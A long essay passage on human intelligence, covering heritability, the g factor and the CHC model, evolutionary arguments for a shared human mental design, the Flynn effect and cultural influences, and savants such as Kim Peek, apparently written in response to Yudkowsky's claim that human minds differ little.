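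Heritability also has no meaning for one person. Borsboom, Kievit and colleagues (2009) point out that a heritability of 80 percent for height does not mean that a man who is two metres tall owes 1.60 metres to his genes and the rest to his environment. They imagine an epidemic that leaves only one survivor. The survivor's height and genes would be unchanged, but height would no longer have a heritability because there would be no variance to divide up.

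The causes of differences within a group also need not explain a difference between groups. Height is highly heritable among the Dutch today, but Dutch men are nearly 20 centimetres taller than they were in the mid-19th century, mostly because of better food and health. Similarly, what makes one human score higher than another may have little to do with what makes humans better at mathematics than chimpanzees. For example, even a strong correlation between brain size and IQ among humans would not prove that brain size explains the difference between the two species.

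### The Cattell–Horn–Carroll model

A single factor does not explain all the correlations. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly than their loadings on g would predict, because both depend on language. In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed seven separate "primary mental abilities", including verbal fluency and perceptual speed, as an alternative to g. But these abilities also correlated with each other, so researchers could extract a general factor from them.

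Psychologists now usually arrange abilities in a hierarchy. Jensen describes how to build one, starting from a made-up set of 243 questions. A researcher groups the questions that correlate most strongly into 27 short tests, such as spelling or memory for digits, then groups the tests into nine narrow factors. These narrow factors also correlate and yield three broad factors, which in turn yield g. At each step the researcher moves what the factors have in common up to the next level, so what remains in each factor no longer correlates with the others.

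The most widely used hierarchy is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) model, which combines the work of three psychologists. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised knowledge, such as vocabulary. The distinction is useful partly because, as Pothos and Widdows note, fluid abilities decline with age while crystallised ones grow. John Horn, Cattell's student, helped add other broad abilities, including visual processing, auditory processing and mental speed. John Carroll reanalysed hundreds of older data sets and in 1993 arranged the abilities in three layers, with many narrow abilities at the bottom, a handful of broad ones in the middle and g at the top. Cattell and Horn had left g out, and psychologists who use the CHC model still disagree about whether to include it.

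The CHC model is a good answer to the complaint that one number hides too much. Two people with an IQ of 100 can have very different profiles, and a school psychologist may care more about the profile than the total. But every layer of the hierarchy comes from correlations between people, so the argument about constants applies to each of them. Crystallised knowledge, for instance, covers how many words people know compared with others their age, but the hierarchy has no separate place for the ability to learn words at all, which allows a three-year-old to talk. Researchers who turn the CHC model into a checklist for AGI are therefore using a list of ways people differ.

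### Does anyone have a g?

The standard factor model of g compares different people and does not describe what happens in the mind of any one of them. According to the model, someone whose g is one unit higher will on average score higher on a test by the size of that test's loading. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argued that the model therefore does not support the common way of speaking about g, as though it were a part of the brain and Einstein had an especially large one.

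In one of their examples, John's intelligence is two standard deviations below average, and people at his level have a 70 percent chance of answering "2 + 2 = ?" correctly. This could mean that each of them gets it right 70 percent of the time, or that 70 percent of them always know the answer and 30 percent never do. If everyone takes the test once, the results look the same either way. To find out which is true of John, a psychologist would have to ask him repeatedly, wiping his memory each time.

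Two variables can be related one way across people and the opposite way within each person. In an example from the 2009 chapter, coffee makes everyone more neurotic, but the people who drink the most coffee are the least neurotic, perhaps because anxious people avoid it. Someone who studied only the differences between people would wrongly conclude that coffee makes people less neurotic.

A factor can be real without being a part of any person, as an example in Jensen's book illustrates. Among three athletes, Tom almost always beats Dick at lifting a barbell, putting the shot and throwing the javelin, and Dick almost always beats Harry. One factor, which Jensen labels "general strength", is enough to describe these results, and it would help predict who wins a fourth event. But none of the three has a muscle for general strength. Tom might win because of long arms, big thighs, a good coach,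 or all of them together.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected to the idea that g could explain test scores without acting inside people, arguing that a cause of someone's test score has to operate within that person. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, replied that Weinberger had clearly spelled out the strong assumptions behind such models. Weinberger is surely right that something in each person's head produces that person's answers, but it need not be the same thing in everyone, and a factor analysis of one-off test results can't show whether it is.

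### Rival explanations of g

Almost nobody disputes that scores on different tests correlate, but researchers disagree about why. The reason matters to anyone who hopes to use g to learn how intelligence works. Spearman left the question open in 1904, when he wrote of one "fundamental function (or group of functions)".

Jensen thought that g has a single kind of cause in the brain. His summary in Psycoloquy's *Call for Book Reviewers* (1999) describes g as "a property of the brain" that causes the correlations without being a mental ability itself. He pointed out that g correlates with brain size, reaction time and the speed at which nerves conduct signals. Scores on tests with higher g loadings also tend to be more heritable. These findings suggest that biology contributes to g, but they don't require a single cause. Similarly, athletic results would correlate with muscle mass and lung capacity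 even if "general strength" were a mixture. Jensen himself stressed in 1994 that factors have no direct implications for how the mind or brain works.

Spearman's contemporary Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations could arise without a general factor. He supposed that the mind contains many independent elements, or "bonds", and that each test uses a random sample of them. Suppose there are 100 bonds of equal importance, and vocabulary uses 81 of them, arithmetic 64 and block puzzles 49. Vocabulary and arithmetic will on average share 81 × 0.64, or about 52 bonds, which produces a correlation of 52/√(81 × 64), or 0.72. The other two correlations are 0.63 and 0.56. These are the same correlations as in the earlier example, from which we extracted a general factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. In Thomson's model, though, the bonds vary independently, and a high g just means having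 many good ones.

Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a more specific idea of this kind, process overlap theory, in 2016. Different tests require different mental processes, but nearly all tests require certain processes, such as keeping attention on the task. A weakness in one of these shared processes lowers scores on many tests, which makes the scores correlate. This theory is more plausible than random sampling because psychologists can measure some of the shared processes separately. For example, scores on working memory tests correlate strongly with scores on reasoning tests.

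Mutualism, a theory that Han van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, explains g by how children develop. Abilities may start out unrelated and then strengthen each other. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, reading teaches the child more about the world, and that knowledge makes new words easier to learn. By the time the child takes an IQ test, the scores correlate, even though there was no common cause at the start. If this is right, correlations should get stronger during childhood. Spearman found no such trend in the link between intelligence and sensory discrimination, but most of his subjects were between nine and fourteen, and much of the strengthening could have happened earlier.

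These theories are hard to tell apart because they can all fit the same correlations, and several could be partly true. None of them describes what humans share. The bonds theory, for example, could explain why people's scores correlate, but not why humans have bonds that chimpanzees lack.

### What test scores predict

IQ tests are still useful, because g predicts things that people care about. Krakauer reports that the g factors from independently designed test batteries correlate with each other at more than 0.95, so g does not depend much on which tests a psychologist chooses.

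The g factor predicts school results better than it predicts other outcomes. In *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (2007), Deary, Strand and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between g at age 11 and overall examination results at 16, which means that g accounted for about 66 percent of the variance in those results.

Researchers long put the correlation between IQ and job performance at 0.51. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) cut it to 0.31, because they thought earlier researchers had overcorrected for the fact that employers only see how well the people they hire perform. A 2023 analysis, also led by Sackett but limited to studies from this century, produced an estimate of 0.22. By these three estimates, IQ explains about 26, 10 and 5 percent of the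 variance in job performance. A test that explains 5 percent can still help an employer choose among thousands of applicants, but it would be a poor basis for judging any one of them.

Test scores also predict how long people live. A 2011 review of 16 studies with more than a million participants found that people who scored one standard deviation higher when young had a 24 percent lower risk of dying during the follow-up period. Childhood illness and poverty can harm both health and test scores, so healthier choices by intelligent people don't explain the whole link.

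### Learning from damage

We can still learn about shared abilities from differences between people, especially when someone loses such an ability. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation but forgot it within minutes, because he could no longer form lasting memories of new events. His IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation.

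So his IQ score largely failed to reflect the loss of an ability that nearly every human depends on all day. But neuroscientists learned from his case that people need the hippocampus to form such memories, which they could hardly have learned from healthy people with ordinary test scores. Iodine is a less dramatic example. It explains none of the variation in IQ where everyone gets enough of it, and researchers found out how much the developing brain needs it by studying places where people had too little.

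Psychologists can use ordinary variation for the same purpose. If people with better working memory also reason better, it is worth testing whether reasoning depends on working memory, and then whether the same is true of chimpanzees. But g alone doesn't identify which abilities might make humans special. Pothos and Widdows point out that other animals show many of the abilities in psychologists' lists, including spatial and emotional ones, at least to some degree. Jensen defined intelligence as what all normal members of a species share, and wrote that this definition had no bearing on normal variation among humans.

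This limitation is also a problem for Yudkowsky. The argument about constants shows that factor analysis would miss a large shared ability, but it does not show that the shared ability is large. IQ, like temperature in Celsius, has no true zero, so an IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70. Test scores therefore can't confirm or refute the claim that the differences between humans are tiny compared with the ability they share. Estimating how much human minds have in common requires other evidence, such as the way genes build brains.

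## How alike human minds are in design

Any two people differ at millions of places in their DNA, but their organs have much the same layout, so a surgeon who has learned anatomy from some bodies can operate on others. *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) explains how bodies can be so alike despite these genetic differences, and argues that minds are alike for the same reason. Yudkowsky largely bases his claim that the differences between people are small on this argument.

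Tooby and Cosmides begin with complex adaptations, which are evolved traits, such as the eye, that need many genes working together. The parts of such a trait depend on each other like the parts of a car engine. A mechanic can fit a radiator hose of another colour without affecting how the engine runs, but a big change to almost any working part will stop the engine unless the mechanic also changes the parts around it. Tooby and Cosmides think the mind is full of complex adaptations, and that each one takes hundreds or thousands of genes to build.

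In sexual reproduction, a child gets a random half of each parent's genes, so a set of genes that only some people carry doesn't stay together for long. The female reproductive system, for example, depends on thousands of genes, and men carry the genes for building a womb too. If only women carried the genes for the female system, and only men carried those for male organs, every child would inherit some of each set and have neither system in working order. Instead, a single gene on the Y chromosome determines which set a body uses. Alligators have no such gene, and the temperature of the egg determines their sex.

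So the genes for any working organ or mental mechanism have to be present in nearly everyone, and inherited differences are mostly matters of degree. Stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity, but everybody has one. Similarly, if humans have a mental mechanism for aggression, some people may inherit a lower threshold for triggering it, but not a different mechanism.

### Pairs of genes and sets of genes

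In 2002 Yudkowsky illustrated the argument by imagining that an eye needs just five genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and that 20 percent of people have each one. The chance of having all five is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 1 in 3,125. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) he used six genes at 10 percent each, which gives one in a million. Hardly anyone with the lens gene would then have the rest of the eye, so the gene would be almost useless and would not spread.

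The more genes a mechanism requires, the closer to universal each one must be for most people to have the whole set. If 99 percent of people have each of six genes, 94 percent have all six. With a hundred genes at 99 percent, only 37 percent have them all. For 90 percent of people to have all hundred, each gene has to be present in about 99.9 percent of them.

Evolution gets round the problem by adding one part at a time. Gene A spreads because it is useful by itself, and then gene B spreads because it improves on A. Yudkowsky wrote that A has to become nearly universal before there is much selection in favour of B. A commenter objected that B can spread when only 20 percent of the population has A, as long as B does no harm to the rest. The commenter was right, and Yudkowsky's own earlier essay, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), contains the method for checking. Suppose B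 gives its carriers 5 percent more children, but only if they also have certain partner genes:

| Partners that B needs | Share of people who have each partner | Average gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.005% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.00005% |

A helpful new mutation's chance of spreading to the whole population is roughly twice its average advantage, so with one partner at 10 percent frequency, B's chance is 1 percent. A mutation that does nothing can also spread by luck, but in a population with 10,000 breeding members, a common estimate for our ancestors, its chance is 1 in 20,000, which makes B 200 times as likely to spread. In a population of that size, selection has little effect on advantages below about 0.005 percent, which is B's advantage with three partners. With five partners, the advantage is a hundred times smaller again,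 and whether B spreads depends almost entirely on luck.

People may therefore well differ in pairs of genes that work together, but we should not expect to meet anyone with an elaborate mental organ, made of many parts, that the rest of us lack. It is much easier for someone to lack one that the rest of us have. Children with two faulty copies of a single gene have phenylketonuria, which causes severe intellectual disability unless they follow a special diet from birth. Another commenter mentioned face blindness, which may affect about 2 percent of people and often goes unnoticed because those who have it learn to recognise their friends in other ways. So "universal" has to allow for exceptions, most of whom will be people who lack something.

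### Why people still inherit differences

*Specialised minds* lists four reasons why inherited differences might persist even if better variants of a gene keep replacing worse ones. The differences may have no effect on how many children people have. Harmful mutations may arise faster than selection can remove them. A good new variant may still be spreading through the population. Or selection may maintain several variants at once, which biologists call balancing selection.

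Balancing selection looks like the strongest challenge to the idea that humans share one design. If birds search for whichever colour of moth is more common, green or brown, the rarer colour does better, so both survive. Similarly, reckless people may do best when most of their neighbours are careful. Penke and Jokela (2016), in *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, thought the evidence on most personality traits was consistent with balancing selection. According to Del Giudice (2025), in *Are heritable individual differences just genetic noise?*, direct tests of genetic data have mostly failed to find it. Del Giudice also thinks these tests are much less informative than people suppose, and that inherited differences could still be useful to those who have them.

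Tooby and Cosmides can accept either answer, because they agree that different versions of a single gene can stay in balance, and that even complicated alternatives can coexist if everyone carries the genes for all of them. A commenter on the 2008 essay brought up an Australian cuttlefish whose smaller males disguise themselves as females to get past bigger rivals. If every male carries the genes for both strategies and something switches one of them on, the case is the same as that of men and women.

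The ruff, a wading bird, is a better counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim that complex adaptations must be universal in a sexual species. Nearly four million years ago, a stretch of its DNA containing about a hundred genes flipped. The reversed stretch can't swap pieces with the normal one, so its genes are inherited together, and males that inherit it look and court differently from other males. Humans have reversed stretches of DNA too, but nobody has found one that produces a distinct kind of mind.

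In *Human Cognitive Diversity*, the philosopher Ingo Brigandt makes the more general criticism that evolutionary psychologists believe in a "monomorphic mind", one mental design that all humans share because selection found it to be the best. Biologists gave up thinking of species as fixed types long ago, and treat the variation between individuals as real and the average as only a statistic. This is a fair criticism of anyone who dismisses differences as noise. But the argument from sex does not assume one best design, because reshuffling would break up two equally good designs just as thoroughly as a good one and a bad one.

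### Thousands of small effects

Harmful mutations seem to matter more than balancing selection for differences in cognitive ability. *Evolutionary and differential psychology* finds very few drawbacks to higher ability, so selection should favour it almost everywhere. But *The evolution of personality disorders* reports that each of us is born with around 70 new mutations, and about half of all human genes play some part in the nervous system. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* describes intelligence as a large target for mutations because so many genes affect it. New harmful variants therefore keep arriving before selection has removed the old ones.

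Genetic studies of cognition fit this picture. Researchers compare the DNA of very many people to find variants that are slightly more common among those who score higher on cognitive tests or stay longer at school. In 2018 a study of 1.1 million people found 1,271 variants linked to years of education. By adding up small effects across the genome, the researchers could account for 11 to 13 percent of the variance in education and 7 to 10 percent of the variance in test scores. *The Golden Age of Behavior Genetics* (2022), a critical review, contrasts this work with the earlier search for single genes with large effects. Prediction now relies on millions of variants, each with a minuscule effect. The effects on education shrink by almost half when researchers compare siblings, so some of the prediction reflects the homes people grew up in.

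Rare genetic variants also affect intelligence. *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence* studied about 20,000 members of Scottish families to look for variants that the usual methods miss, and found that these account for more than half of the genetic variance in intelligence. We would expect this if natural selection keeps the more harmful variants rare.

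This evidence supports Tooby and Cosmides on the main point. They had compared inherited differences to thousands of microscopic injuries scattered at random through identical brains, and the geneticists found thousands of small effects and no genes for separate kinds of mind. But they were probably wrong to think that most of the variation doesn't affect survival or reproduction, since researchers have linked personality differences to both.

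### Breeding beyond the existing range

Many small genetic effects can add up to a large one. In 1896 agronomists at the University of Illinois began sowing maize from only the ears with the oiliest kernels. The kernels were about 5 percent oil at the start and about 20 percent a century later, far more than in any ear of the original crop. Geneticists who later crossed the oily line with one bred for low oil found about 50 regions of the genome that affected oil content, most of them only slightly. New mutations may have helped, but the breeders largely combined variants that had been scattered across different plants.

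Behaviour can change quickly too. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding from the tamest foxes on a fur farm. The 2010 post *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* recounts that within forty years he had foxes that enjoyed human company, some of them with floppy ears. The foxes had a head start, because their ancestors came from Canadian farms where breeders had already been selecting them for decades. The post summarises a contested book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who think that selection has also altered human minds since our ancestors spread around the world.

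But even Cochran and Harpending concede that 50,000 years is probably too short for new complex adaptations. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay gives a formula that shows why:

generations to become universal = 2 × ln(population size) ÷ advantage

In a population of a million, a gene with a 1 percent advantage needs about 2,760 generations (2 × 13.8 ÷ 0.01) to spread through the population. At 25 years per generation, that is 69,000 years for a single gene. Stronger selection works faster, and the foxes' breeders were extremely strict, but tameness probably didn't require a new mechanism. Wild foxes already have a fear response, and the breeders weakened it.

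The physicist Stephen Hsu thinks that people could be bred or engineered far beyond the present human range of intelligence just by combining genetic variants that already exist. As a simplified example, suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence equally, and that everyone has a 50 percent chance of having the better version of each. The average number of better versions per person is then 5,000, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 50. About one person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average, with 5,150 or more. A person with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average, the figure Hsu has suggested.

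The calculation assumes that the effects keep adding up no matter how many of the variants one person has. In maize they did so for a long time, but a kernel only has to store more oil, while a brain has to coordinate thousands of processes. Some variants that help in an ordinary brain might do nothing or cause harm in a brain with so many of them. I would treat the figure of 100 as an upper limit under generous assumptions, though Hsu is probably right that the smartest people alive are far below the limit for our species.

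In the same simplified case, nearly everyone who has ever lived would have between 4,800 and 5,200 of the better versions, a narrow band in the middle of the possible range of 0 to 10,000. This fits Yudkowsky's view that humans are tightly bunched. But it also means that combining enough of the "surface" variation between people in one person could produce a mind very unlike any of ours, which is awkward for his view.

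### When species differences were individual differences

The hardest objection is that every genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees was once a difference between individuals. Some ancestor was born with a new mutation, and for thousands of years afterwards some people had it and some didn't. If evolution turned apes into humans by accumulating such differences, it seems odd to call the differences between people today superficial.

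Tooby and Cosmides accept that natural selection works on inherited variation, which they describe as "the raw material out of which future adaptations may someday be made". But they argue that we shouldn't confuse this variation with the adaptations that selection produces. When a gene becomes universal, later genes can depend on it, so the universal genes come to work together. About 260,000 generations have passed since the human and chimpanzee lines split. If a gene takes 2,760 generations to become universal, that is enough time for about 90 genes to spread one after another, in addition to all those that could spread at the same time. The genetic differences between two living people have not been through this process, and each generation reshuffles them.

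The number of DNA differences is not enough to determine how much they matter. Two people differ at roughly one DNA letter in a thousand, and a human and a chimpanzee differ at about twelve in a thousand, so by this measure the difference between the species is only about twelve times as large as the difference between two people. Most of the differences in both comparisons have no effect, and the count does not show whether the rest work together.

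The answer is good if what separates us from chimpanzees is mostly new machinery, but much weaker if it is mostly more of something, such as a larger brain. Genes that each add a little brain tissue don't depend on particular other genes to work, and the maize shows how much a quantity can change without any new parts. The differences between people and the differences between species would then vary only in size, not in kind. We can't tell from the argument from sex whether the gap comes mostly from new machinery or from more of the same. The argument does give Yudkowsky good grounds for saying that Einstein's brain had the same design as anyone else's, but the same design can perform very differently when thousands of its settings differ.

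### What people learn

People also differ because they grow up in different places. Tooby and Cosmides distinguish the inborn mechanisms that people share from the psychology we can observe, which depends on what those mechanisms have encountered. Children in Seoul and Paris have the same sort of ability to learn language, but they end up speaking different languages. Korean children adopted early by French families grow up speaking French like their neighbours, so the difference between Korean and French speakers is in what they learned.

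The anthropologist Donald Brown compiled a long list of human universals, things that people do in every known society. They tell stories and jokes, make promises, keep secrets, hold weddings and get jealous. The list is good evidence that people have a lot in common, but it doesn't show that each item has its own genetic basis. All peoples use fire, for instance, probably because it is so useful and easy to copy. Research has also cast doubt on some supposed universals. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that people in every known culture show the basic emotions with the same facial expressions. Psychologists have since found that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea tend to read the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners call fearful as a threat.

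Reading is not a universal skill. People invented writing a little over 5,000 years ago, or about 200 generations, which is far too recent for humans to have evolved a complex adaptation for reading. Yet readers have a patch of the left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words, in about the same place whether they read English or Chinese, and adults who learn to read late in life develop it too. Learning to read also changes how people handle speech. When researchers in Portugal asked adults who had never learned to read to drop the first sound of a word, most could not do it, while people from similar backgrounds who had taken literacy classes as adults usually could. Culture therefore changes minds and even brains, but in this case it does so in much the same way in everyone who is taught to read.

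The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. When experimenters laid out a row of spools of thread, Pirahã adults could put down one balloon for each spool without much trouble. When the experimenters hid the spools first, the adults made mistakes that grew with the number of spools, as mistakes do when people estimate. English speakers make the same kind of mistake when they have to repeat other words during the task and so can't count in their heads. This strongly suggests that both groups have the same underlying sense of quantity, and that number words are an additional tool that English speakers have.

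Average IQ scores rose by almost 3 points per decade during the 20th century in the countries with good records. This trend is called the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn. Testers periodically reset the average to 100, so the rise appears only when people take an old test and are scored by its original norms. Young Dutch men tested in 1982 scored about 20 points higher on a test of abstract patterns than those tested in 1952. At 3 points per decade, an average person from 1920 would score about 70 by the norms of 2020, which is near the usual threshold for intellectual disability.

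Nobody thinks that most people in 1920 were disabled, and genes can't change that much in four generations. In Norway scores rose and then started falling, and researchers found the same pattern when they compared brothers, so a change in which families have children can't explain it there. Better food, better health, more schooling and more practice with abstract problems probably contributed to the rise. Flynn liked to cite the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with villagers in Uzbekistan in the 1930s. Luria told them that all bears in the far north are white, named a place in the far north and asked what colour the bears there were. Some answered that they had never been there and couldn't say. They could reason well about things they knew, but had not picked up the school habit of reasoning from whatever the questioner tells you.

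Psychologists may have missed much of this variety because of whom they study. In a survey of leading psychology journals, 96 percent of experimental subjects came from Western industrialised countries, which had about 12 percent of the world's population. Joseph Henrich and colleagues call such people WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. They are unusually individualistic and trusting of strangers, and, as Brigandt notes, most people in the world do not share their psychology.

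Even so, some claims about cultural differences have gone too far. A common example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer or shorter depending on which way the arrowheads at its ends point. In the 1960s researchers reported that it hardly affected San foragers in the Kalahari, and some suggested that people learn to see it by living among square buildings. In 2025 Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone pointed out that various animals and children born blind who have only just gained their sight also see the illusion.

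A definition of intelligence based on what humans in general can do has to specify whether it means skills that people have or skills they could learn. Reading and arithmetic count only in the second sense, since nearly any child could learn them with the right teaching, but only about one adult in eight could read in 1820. The second sense is closer to what people want from the definition, but it is harder to test. A psychologist who spent years testing Pirahã adults on arithmetic would learn very little about what their children could do at school.

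## Einstein, savants and what exceptional people show

If all human minds share one basic design, exceptional people should show how much performance can vary within it. Two test cases are savants, who have one or a few outstanding skills alongside serious difficulties in other areas, and scientific geniuses, of whom Einstein is the usual example.

### Kim Peek

Most people know savants from the film *Rain Man* (1988), in which Dustin Hoffman plays Raymond Babbitt, an autistic man. Scientific American's *Where do Savant Skills Come From?* describes a scene in which Raymond reads a waitress's name tag and recites her phone number, because he has memorised the phone book. The screenwriter, Barry Morrow, based Raymond partly on Kim Peek, a man from Utah he had met in 1984. But the plot is invented, and Peek had no diagnosis of autism.

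The psychiatrists Darold Treffert and Daniel Christensen described the real Peek in Scientific American's *Inside the Mind of a Savant*. He read a page in eight to ten seconds and had learned some 9,000 books by heart. He knew every American zip code and could give directions between any two major US cities. When an interviewer mentioned being born on 31 March 1956, Peek answered in less than a second that the day was the Saturday of Easter weekend. In his fifties he began playing the piano, picking out passages from pieces he had heard decades earlier.

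He could not button his clothes or manage daily chores, and he had great difficulty with abstract ideas, including many common proverbs. When his father asked him in a restaurant to lower his voice, he slid down in his chair, which lowered his voice box. Yet he made good puns and understood much of what he had memorised, which is unusual among savants.

Christensen scanned Peek's brain in 1988 and found a malformed cerebellum, which may explain his clumsiness. Peek also had no corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that normally connects the two halves of the brain. His IQ was 87, but his subtest scores ranged from the intellectual disability range to the superior range. The psychologists who tested him concluded that the overall score did not describe his abilities.

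Peek would have had time to read that many books, though this doesn't show that he remembered every page of them. An article from January 2004 put the total at 7,600, so he must have read about 1,400 more in the next two years, or two a day. At his speed, a 300-page book takes 40 to 50 minutes.

### How common savants are

In the 2004 article, reprinted in Scientific American's *Uncommon Genius* (2006), Treffert and Gregory Wallace estimated that one in ten autistic people has savant syndrome, compared with one in 2,000 people with brain damage or an intellectual disability. About half of savants are autistic. Most savants have modest skills, such as memorising licence plates. Treffert and Wallace thought that fewer than 50 living people were "prodigious" savants, whose skills would be remarkable in anyone.

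Newer estimates for autistic people are much higher. *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism* (Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron, 2014) found special skills in 62.6 percent of 254 autistic people in Montreal, based on interviews with parents. A skill counted if it was above both the person's own general level and what is normal for that age, even if the person had since lost it. An earlier study with similar interview questions, but only about current skills, found 13 percent.

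Estimates of how common exceptional skills are in autism also depend on who is asked. According to Simply Psychology's *Identification Of Exceptional Skills In Autistic Children*, parents in a 2023 study reported such skills in 53 percent of autistic schoolchildren, teachers in 21 percent and a clinical psychologist in 29 percent. These studies suggest that uneven abilities are common in autism, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how many people resemble Kim Peek.

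### Practice, attention to detail and loss of inhibition

Some savant skills are easier to learn than they look. A date moves forward one weekday each year, because 365 days are 52 weeks and one day, and one more whenever a 29 February falls in between. For example, 31 March 2026 was a Tuesday. The 70 years since 31 March 1956 include 17 leap days, so the weekday has moved forward 87 days, or twelve weeks and three days. Counting back three days from Tuesday gives Saturday, as Peek said. Almost anyone could learn this with practice, but very few people want to practise it for years.

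Savants may practise more because they are more obsessive. Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, gave questionnaires to 44 autistic people with savant skills, 36 autistic people without them and 31 people with neither autism nor savant skills. The savants reported more obsessional behaviour than the other autistic people, especially a need to get things "just right". They also reported being more sensitive to sights and sounds, and keener on working out the rules behind things.

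Another theory is that savants pay unusual attention to detail, and so notice patterns that other people miss. Autistic savants and other autistic people both reported more attention to detail than the controls, but the savants did not clearly report more than the other autistic people. Hughes and colleagues then spent about 35 minutes teaching calendar rules to a smaller sample, including 13 savants who had never learned the skill. The savants averaged 14.7 correct answers out of 20, compared with 15.4 for people who were neither autistic nor savants. They also took longer, about 18 seconds on the harder questions compared with 12, perhaps because they checked their answers.

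These savants showed no instant gift for a typical savant skill. But they were included because they said they had a talent beyond the general population's, and most came from a research database that listed 553 autistic savants, more than ten times Treffert and Wallace's figure for prodigious savants in the whole world. Most of them were therefore probably not prodigious savants, and one who was, such as Peek, might have done very differently.

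*Explaining and inducing savant skills* (Snyder, 2009) proposes that everyone has savant skills but normally cannot use them. On this theory, the brain registers far more detail than we notice but suppresses it in favour of meaning, and savants suppress less of it. The best evidence comes from people who acquire such skills late, such as some patients with dementia who begin to paint well as the disease damages the left side of the brain.

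Snyder's team tried to produce the effect by using magnetic pulses to quieten part of the left temporal lobe in 12 healthy volunteers. The volunteers saw between 50 and 150 dots for a second and a half and guessed how many there were. Ten guessed more accurately just after the pulses, and eight of those got worse again within an hour. The result is intriguing, but the improvement was much smaller than the ability of the autistic twins who reportedly glanced at some spilled matches and both said "111". Snyder called the evidence preliminary and asked other laboratories to repeat the experiments. Loss of inhibition also can't fully explain Peek's recall of zip codes, because he had to read them first.

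### Are savants mutants?

*Are superhuman savants real?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, uses savants to test Yudkowsky's claim that there can be no X-Men, the comic-book mutants with complicated powers that other people lack. His argument is that sexual reproduction breaks up any large set of genes that only some people carry. The post accepts this logic but points out that applying it requires knowing which abilities need complicated new machinery. One of its examples is Stephen Wiltshire, an autistic artist who drew New York on a nineteen-foot sheet after a 20-minute helicopter flight, reportedly with the right number of windows. The post argues that if a genetic quirk or a brain injury can produce such a skill, our intuitions about which minds are similar in design are poor.

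One reader had looked into several savants as a graduate student and concluded that all of them had practised an enormous amount. Another agreed that practice could explain calendar calculation but not exceptional memory. Ordinary people who win memory contests use elaborate techniques, such as placing each item in an imagined building, whereas Peek apparently just read. This reader suspected that some savants' brains learn in the usual way but with unusual settings, such as a different learning rate or density of connections.

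The second reader's distinction between an unusual setting and a new organ largely answers the objection to Yudkowsky's argument. The most striking oddity in Peek's brain was a missing part, and the argument from sex allows for people who lack something. But the post is still right about our intuitions. Someone who had never heard of Peek might well have guessed that memorising thousands of books would take an extra mental organ. If it takes only unusual settings, we cannot infer the size of a difference in design from the size of a difference in skill, and people who share a design may still differ greatly in skill.

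### Multiple intelligences

The psychologist Howard Gardner drew a different lesson from savants. In *Frames of Mind* (1983), he used them as part of the evidence for his theory that people have at least seven separate intelligences, including linguistic, musical and spatial ones. "Blind Tom" Bethune, a 19th-century pianist, could say fewer than 100 words but played more than 7,000 pieces. Gardner reasoned that if musical skill can survive when language hardly develops, the two must rely on different parts of the mind. Treffert and Christensen thought Peek's case supported the same view.

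Savants show that a person can be exceptional at one skill and poor at others, but this is compatible with g. The g factor describes a pattern across a whole population, and a few people with very unusual brains barely affect it. Similarly, tall people tend to have long arms, and someone who has lost an arm does not refute that correlation. Even among autistic people, talent and IQ tend to go together. In the Montreal study, those with a special skill had an average IQ of about 90, compared with 80 for those without one.

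Many savant skills are also narrower than Gardner's intelligences. Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian whom Luria studied for years, had an immense memory, but according to *Hyper memory, synaesthesia, savants Luria and Borges revisited* he had severe trouble with categories, abstraction and metaphor. Knowing what "lower your voice" means takes more than knowing the words. Nearly every adult understands it without effort, so it seems unremarkable until someone like Peek gets it wrong. That is a point in favour of defining intelligence by what most people can do. Peek beat almost everyone at memorising books and still depended on his father to get through the day. (*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* expects AI to be uneven in its own way, with superhuman and subhuman abilities side by side.)

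### Einstein's brain

By the age of ten, Einstein, like the other children in his class, could do most of what separates humans from chimpanzees. He spoke in full sentences, could work out why a teacher was angry, could plan an afternoon, and knew that a cup pushed off a table would fall. As an adult, he held down a job at the Swiss patent office, as his colleagues did.

In 1905, aged 26, Einstein published papers on particles of light, the jiggling of grains in water, special relativity and the equivalence of mass and energy. General relativity took him another ten years, and he needed help with the mathematics from his friend Marcel Grossmann. *Taare Zameen Par and dyslexic savants* quotes him as saying that words did "not seem to play any role" in his scientific thinking. He reported using images instead, some of them "muscular". Many people think in images, so this alone does not explain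 his achievements.

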